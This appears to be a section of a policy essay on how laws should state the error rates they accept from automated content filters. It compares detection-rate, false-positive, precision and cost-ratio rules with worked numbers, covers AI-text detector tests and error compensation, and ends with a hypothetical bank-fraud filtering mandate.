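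## How should a law state the errors it accepts?

A legislator can write a numerical rule as a minimum detection rate, a maximum false positive rate, a minimum precision, a maximum number of people wrongly affected per year, or a ratio of the harm of a wrongful flag to the benefit of a catch, which determines the threshold for flagging. To compare these rules, suppose a service screens a billion items a year with a filter that detects 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent ones. Suppose also that one catch is worth ten wrongful flags, a ratio of 0.1, and that each flag affects a different person.

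The filter makes about 100,000 wrongful flags whether one item in 10,000 is harmful or one in 100,000. But at the lower rate, its correct flags fall from 90,000 to 9,000 and its precision falls from 47% to 8%. If each correct flag counts as +10 and each wrongful flag as −1, the net benefit drops from +800,000 to −10,000. A good rule should allow the filter at the higher rate and require that it be stopped or changed at the lower one.

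| Rule | Limit in this example | One item in 10,000 is harmful | One item in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum detection rate | 90% | Passes | Passes |
| Maximum false positive rate | 0.01% | Passes | Passes |
| Minimum precision | 9.1%, the break-even value | Passes | Fails |
| Maximum number of people wrongly affected | 100,000 a year | Passes | Passes |
| Cost ratio | 0.1 | The threshold rises slightly | The threshold rises a lot |

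Three of the rules allow the filter in both cases, because the base rate hardly affects what they measure.

### What each rule leads companies to do

A minimum detection rate gives a company a reason to lower its threshold and no reason to avoid false alarms. It is also easy to game. Nobody knows how many harmful items are on the service, so the company has to report results from a test set. If that set contains 900 familiar images and 100 new ones, a filter that catches all the familiar images and only ten of the new ones has a detection rate of 91%.

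If a law sets a maximum false positive rate, a company can comply by setting the filter to flag almost nothing. It can also dilute the rate. If the filter wrongly flags 0.02% of a billion posts, the company can also screen a billion automatically generated thumbnails that never trigger a flag, and report a rate of 0.01%.

A minimum precision does take the base rate into account, and an auditor can check it by reviewing a sample of flags. But a company can meet it by flagging only the few most obvious items. Repeated copies of an item can also inflate precision. In the failing case above, another 1,000 correct flags for copies of one known picture would raise precision from 8% to the required 9.1%, even though just as many innocent people would be affected.

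A yearly maximum on the number of people wrongly flagged makes sense where something has a fixed capacity, such as a police unit that reads reports. Otherwise, its strictness depends too much on the size of the service. A limit of 100,000 people is strict for a service with a billion items but has no effect on a forum with 50,000 members. A company that reached its limit in October would have to switch the filter off until January, and offenders could force an earlier shutdown by posting harmless material designed to set off false alarms.

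A cost ratio in the law fixes how many wrongful flags one catch is worth, and the company must find the threshold with the greatest net benefit. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the example filter corresponds to a detector with *g* = 5. The table compares the filter's original setting with the one the cost ratio implies.

| Base rate | Setting | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Net benefit |
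|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% detection | 90,000 | 100,000 | +800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Cost ratio of 0.1 | 86,800 | 52,000 | +816,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% detection | 9,000 | 100,000 | −10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Cost ratio of 0.1 | 7,450 | 7,100 | +67,000 |

A company could game this rule by misreporting the base rate. If it claimed 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was 1 in 100,000, it could keep the looser threshold and produce 52,000 wrongful flags instead of 7,100.

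A regulator can detect this without knowing the base rate by checking only the flags that barely crossed the threshold. At the best threshold, these borderline flags do as much good as harm on average. If one correct flag does as much good as ten wrongful flags do harm, about one in 11 borderline flags should be correct. At the dishonest company's threshold, only about one in 100 would be. If far more than one in 11 were correct, the threshold would be too high and the company would be missing harm it ought to catch.

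The cost ratio is therefore the best of the five rules for choosing a threshold, if independent reviewers can judge the borderline items. It doesn't limit how unevenly errors fall on different groups, so a law also needs to set a maximum for that unevenness.

### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas, who tested AI-text detectors, propose a version of the maximum false positive rate that they call a *policy cap*. An institution decides what share of human writing it is willing to flag wrongly. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within that share and compares how much AI text the detectors miss. This is fairer than using the same threshold for every detector, because a score of 0.7 can mean different things from one detector to another. An institution that worries more about missed AI text can cap the share missed instead.

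A small change in the cap on false positives can greatly change how much AI text a detector misses. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. With a cap of 0.5%, it missed all of them. Its measured false positive rate jumped from zero to 0.7% with nothing in between, presumably because some human passages received the same top score as the AI ones. Legislators should see the detectors' error rates at different caps before choosing one, since a slightly stricter cap could rule out a useful product.

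The test included too few human passages to check the strictest cap, 0.01%. It had 1,992, so a single mistake gives an error rate of 0.05%, which was Pangram's rate under that cap.

Jabarian and Imas call caps of 0.5% to 1% reasonable. That may be true for a publisher who receives a lot of AI text, but these caps would allow five to ten million wrongful flags on a billion human-written posts. They also suggest that a strict cap would let students use AI to correct their grammar without being flagged. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It tested five detectors and found that all would flag too many reviews that people had written and AI had only polished. A cap can't make a rule enforceable if software can't tell permitted use from forbidden use.

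### Can a law put a price on rights?

Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that anyone who makes rules for online speech has to choose between kinds of error, whether or not they admit it. In March 2020, for example, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks. Its software then blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' advertisements still got through. Some errors of both kinds were inevitable at Facebook's scale, so the ban should be judged by whether it was better to block some volunteers or to let more scammers through. According to Douek, legislators also choose between kinds of error when they set very short deadlines for removing posts, because these deadlines push platforms to remove too much, but legislators rarely say so.

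One objection is that safety and free speech can't be measured in a common unit. Antonin Scalia, a US Supreme Court justice, compared balancing such interests to "judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Another objection, from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that something isn't a right if it gives way whenever the benefits are large enough.

Douek replies that refusing to balance only hides the balancing that already happens. Balancing also doesn't have to favour removal, because a court or legislature can give speech a very high weight. Balancing may even protect speech, since it requires the least restrictive measure that works, and labelling content is less restrictive than deleting it.

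These replies are convincing about the need to choose, but they don't fully answer Dworkin. Under a cost ratio, ten wrongful flags against one person count the same as one flag against each of ten people, and a large enough benefit can justify any number of them. A law can meet part of this objection with limits that the ratio can't override, such as a maximum false positive rate for speakers of each language. Someone who thinks no innocent message should ever be blocked will still reject the law, but would have to reject every filter.

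Companies could also use an accepted error rate as an excuse for carelessness. In 2020 Facebook left up a militia's event page that asked people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake", but users had reported the event 455 times, making up 66% of all event reports that day. An accepted error rate shouldn't excuse ignoring such warnings, so a law should separately require companies to investigate repeated complaints.

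People who agree on how harmful each kind of error is may still need different thresholds. Cloudflare, a web security and hosting company, let its customers choose how closely an image had to match known child abuse images to be flagged. It reasoned that this would catch more abuse than a single setting. A law can allow for such differences by fixing how heavily to weigh false matches against missed ones, rather than fixing the threshold itself.

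### How many items does a test need?

Suppose a filter makes no mistakes on *n* innocent items. If its actual false positive rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on that rate. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 innocent items without a mistake. Confirming the rate of 1 in 50 billion claimed for PhotoDNA would take about 150 billion, nearly 16 times as many as Microsoft screened in 2024.

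The difference between a claimed and a confirmed error rate can matter a lot. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, reports that one track of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, was rejecting 18% of its submissions without review because the detector Pangram had marked them as fully AI-generated. In Pangram's own audits, its false positive rate was about 1 in 10,000. If that rate applies to these papers, about one rejection in 2,200 is a mistake. If the true rate for such papers were 1%, about one in 22 would be.

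Good detectors often fail a test that allows no mistakes. If the limit is 1 mistake in 10,000 items, a detector with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000 would still make at least one mistake on 30,000 items 78% of the time. A larger test can allow some mistakes. With 300,000 items and at most 20 mistakes allowed, this detector would pass about 92% of the time, while a detector exactly at the limit would pass less than 4% of the time.

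These figures assume that the items are independent. A test on 30,000 photographs from 30 families is much less informative than a test on one photograph from each of 30,000 families, because a filter that misjudges one picture of a baby's bath will probably misjudge similar pictures from the same family.

### Whose material should the test use?

A test for wrongful flags can use material that is certain to be innocent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors wrongly flagged very few essays, but a higher share of applicants, since each applicant submitted several. Counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI and accepting lower confidence raised the share of essays it wrongly flagged about tenfold. The researchers couldn't estimate how much AI writing the detectors missed, because they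 didn't know which recent applicants had used AI.

However, old essays don't represent how people write now. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human writing that AI had lightly edited. GLTR, an older method, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts and 41% of those with extremely minor edits by GPT-4o. If the law permits such edits and a fifth of innocent writers start using them, GLTR's false positive rate would double to nearly 14% without any change to the software. More recent detectors may be more accurate on such text, but a new test would be needed to confirm that.

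The main test should therefore use live traffic. A company can run the filter for a few months without acting on its flags, and have people check the flagged items. To count false alarms, they need to check only those items, and the example filter would flag about 190 per million.

Measuring misses takes far more work. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a detection rate of 90%, reviewers would have to check about a million unflagged items to find ten that the filter missed. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would find some of them faster.

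Specially built test sets are still useful for finding a filter's weaknesses. When Ofcom was considering independent tests, it planned to include extra "near-neighbours", innocent items that resemble the target, such as adult pornography in a test for child abuse images. It also wanted to use data that developers had never seen and to update it regularly as online content changed. Such a test shows which innocent items a filter confuses with harmful ones, but not how often this happens on a real service.

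Each language needs its own test. If 0.1% of a service's posts are in Maltese and the filter wrongly flags 2% of them, those mistakes add only 0.002 percentage points to the overall error rate. Confirming an error rate of 1 in 10,000 in each of the 24 official EU languages requires testing at least 720,000 innocent items in total.

Researchers have paid little attention to how detectors perform on some languages and kinds of writing. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) notes this gap for Arabic. A review, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), cites false positive rates above 8% for medical papers in some types of journal. It also reports that literature reviews are especially prone to false flags, presumably because their style is so formal.

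A law should also require a new test after any substantial change to the software. Cyacomb, which makes detection software, asked which changes would take a product outside its British accreditation, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026). A simple rule would be to count a change as substantial if it alters more than a small share of the filter's decisions on a fixed set of items.

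### A test plan before the filter starts

Wilde argues that nobody can measure in advance how well a filter finds unseen abuse images, and proposes different rules for listed and unlisted material. For listed material, companies would regularly measure the filter's performance on unfiltered traffic and publish the results. For unlisted material, an authority could order a search only after someone had registered a plan for testing it. The plan would specify how testers will establish which new images are abuse, who will do this, what they will compare the results with, and when.

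Registering the plan first prevents a company from trying several tests and publishing the most flattering one. It may also show that no workable test exists, in which case Wilde would not allow the order. For example, a 2003 report by the US National Academies concluded that supporters of the polygraph couldn't show that it did no net harm, because nobody had solved the problem of validating it.

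A company could register an excellent plan, follow it exactly and still find that 99% of the flags are wrong. The law therefore also has to state in advance which results would end the search.

### Matching the consequence to the confidence

A law can attach different consequences to different flags. Suppose that stopping a harmful post is worth $1,000, while wrongly delaying an innocent one costs $10, removing it costs $100, and closing the account costs $1,000. Delay is then justified when the chance that the post is harmful exceeds about 1%, removal when it exceeds about 9%, and closing the account when it exceeds 50%. This assumes that all three measures stop the same amount of harm. If a milder measure stops less, the chance must be higher to justify using it.

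If a platform labels some false stories, readers may assume that unlabelled stories are true. Douek mentions this effect as a reason to test labels before relying on them.

### Penalties for careless removals and notices

The law should make companies pay for wrongful removals as well as for misses, to offset the incentive to remove too much. The payment has to account for people who never complain. If a wrongful removal does $100 of harm and one victim in ten obtains a reversal, a payment of $1,000 per reversal makes the company bear the full harm on average. A $1,000 payment would also lead more people to appeal, and the payment should fall as appeals increase.

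People who send careless notices should face a cost too. In the United States, a victim of a false copyright notice has to show that the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts, and proving damages can be difficult. Seng points out that sending one more request costs almost nothing, while some agents earn more by sending more. He proposes three changes:

1. Senders would swear to the accuracy of the whole notice under penalty of perjury, instead of only to their authority to act for the owner.
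2. They would check that each link works before reporting it, and state when they checked.
3. Services that receive many notices could put error-prone senders in a "slow lane" and handle their requests after everyone else's. A sender might qualify by being among the worst 10% and having an error rate above, say, 5%, averaged over about six months.

The slow lane is attractive because it needs no lawsuit and wouldn't delay large senders with accurate software. But the 10% condition could miss the senders who do the most damage. A company with a 6% error rate on ten million requests makes 600,000 mistakes, yet it would avoid the slow lane if enough tiny senders had worse rates. Applying the 5% limit to every large sender would be better. Urgent requests, such as those about intimate images, should stay out of the slow lane, because the victim may not be to blame for an agent's bad record.

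### Protection, expiry and suspension

A company that meets the standard needs legal protection for the harm its filter misses. Otherwise it could comply with a limit on false alarms and still be sued over each miss, which would push it to lower the filter's threshold again. The protection should last only as long as the company passes its tests.

An expiry date makes the government show that the filter works before renewing the mandate. The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child abuse, for example, would limit how long each detection order may run, with longer limits for known images than for grooming. But legislators can renew a law out of habit, so renewal should depend on published error rates.

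If a faulty update causes a surge of false alarms, the regulator should be able to suspend the filter within days instead of waiting for the expiry date. But attackers might cause such a surge on purpose to get the filter switched off, so it is safer to suspend only the automatic consequence of a flag and let people continue to review the flags.

### What medical screening requires

Health services have long faced the question of when to test large numbers of people who mostly have nothing wrong with them. In 1968 the World Health Organization published a list of ten criteria by Wilson and Jungner, which still influences screening programmes. Several of them apply to filters:

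| Criterion for a disease | Equivalent for a filter |
|---|---|
| The disease is an important problem | The material does serious harm |
| A suitable test exists, and people find it acceptable | The detector passes on live traffic, and users accept the inspection |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Enough reviewers and investigators can handle the flags |
| Doctors agree on whom to treat | The law defines what is unlawful and what follows a flag |
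| The cost is reasonable compared with other medical spending | The money wouldn't do more good elsewhere, such as in more investigators |

The third row would disqualify some mandates that have good detectors. If police can't investigate the reports they already receive, a filter that sends them more correct reports may achieve little.

The comparison with medicine has limits. Offenders change their behaviour to avoid detection, which a tumour doesn't do. Patients can usually decline a test, and those who accept the risk of a false alarm may also be the ones whose lives the test saves. A person wrongly flagged by a filter usually gets no benefit, because the filter protects somebody else. Doctors can often settle a doubtful result with a biopsy, whereas a reviewer may never learn why somebody took a photograph. These differences are reasons to demand stronger evidence for a compulsory filter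 than for a voluntary medical test.

### The numbers in one hypothetical mandate

Suppose a law requires large social networks to detect public posts that impersonate a bank in order to steal money. Fraud is a convenient example because most of its harm is financial. A fraudulent post costs its victims $500 on average, and wrongly holding back an innocent post costs its author $50, so a catch is worth ten wrongful flags. The law could set these terms:

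| Term | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a flag | The service holds the post, and a person decides within four hours | A mistake does limited harm |
| Cost ratio | 0.1 | $50 divided by $500 |
| Check of the threshold | Of the 1,000 flags closest to it each quarter, 60 to 130 are right | The target is 91, and the range allows for chance |
| Limit for each language | Wrongful flags on at most 0.02% of innocent posts | A higher benefit can't override it |
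| Test of that limit | At most 20 mistakes on 150,000 innocent posts | A filter at the limit would pass less than 4% of the time |
| Compensation | $50 for every wrongful hold, paid automatically | Nobody has to appeal |
| Suspension | Automatic holds stop if fewer than one in 11 of a month's flags are right | The filter is then doing more harm than good |
| Duration | Three months of testing without holding posts, then two years | Renewal requires published results |

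There is no minimum detection rate, because the quarterly check already prevents a company from setting the threshold too high. A company that meets the terms isn't liable for the frauds it misses. Automatic compensation gives the company's reviewers a reason to call innocent posts fraudulent, so the regulator has outsiders check a random sample of their decisions.

If one post in 10,000 is fraudulent, the detector with *g* = 5 would catch 87% of the frauds in a billion posts and hold about 52,000 innocent posts. It would prevent about $43 million of losses and do $2.6 million of harm, before the cost of review. The table shows how the best setting changes if the base rate or the value of catching a fraud is ten times higher or lower. Each cell gives the share of frauds caught and the number of innocent posts held, ignoring the limit for each language.

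| | A catch is worth 1 wrongful hold | Worth 10 | Worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 posts is fraudulent | 87%; 52,000 | 94%; 312,000 | 98%; 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74%; 7,100 | 87%; 52,000 | 94%; 312,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 58%; 780 | 74%; 7,100 | 87%; 52,000 |

A tenfold change in the base rate moves the threshold exactly as far as a tenfold change in the value of a catch. If legislators had required 90% detection instead, the filter would do more harm than good in three of the nine cells: the bottom left corner, the cell above it, and the cell to its right.

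In the three cells at the top right, the best setting would wrongly hold more than 0.02% of innocent posts, so the limit for each language determines the setting instead. This reduces the net benefit by 4% in the corner cell and by only 0.4% in the other two. With a good detector, then, protecting every language group reduces the net benefit only slightly. With the weaker detector from the earlier model (*g* = 4), the same limit would reduce it by about 9% when one post in 1,000 is fraudulent and catching a fraudulent post is worth ten wrongful holds.
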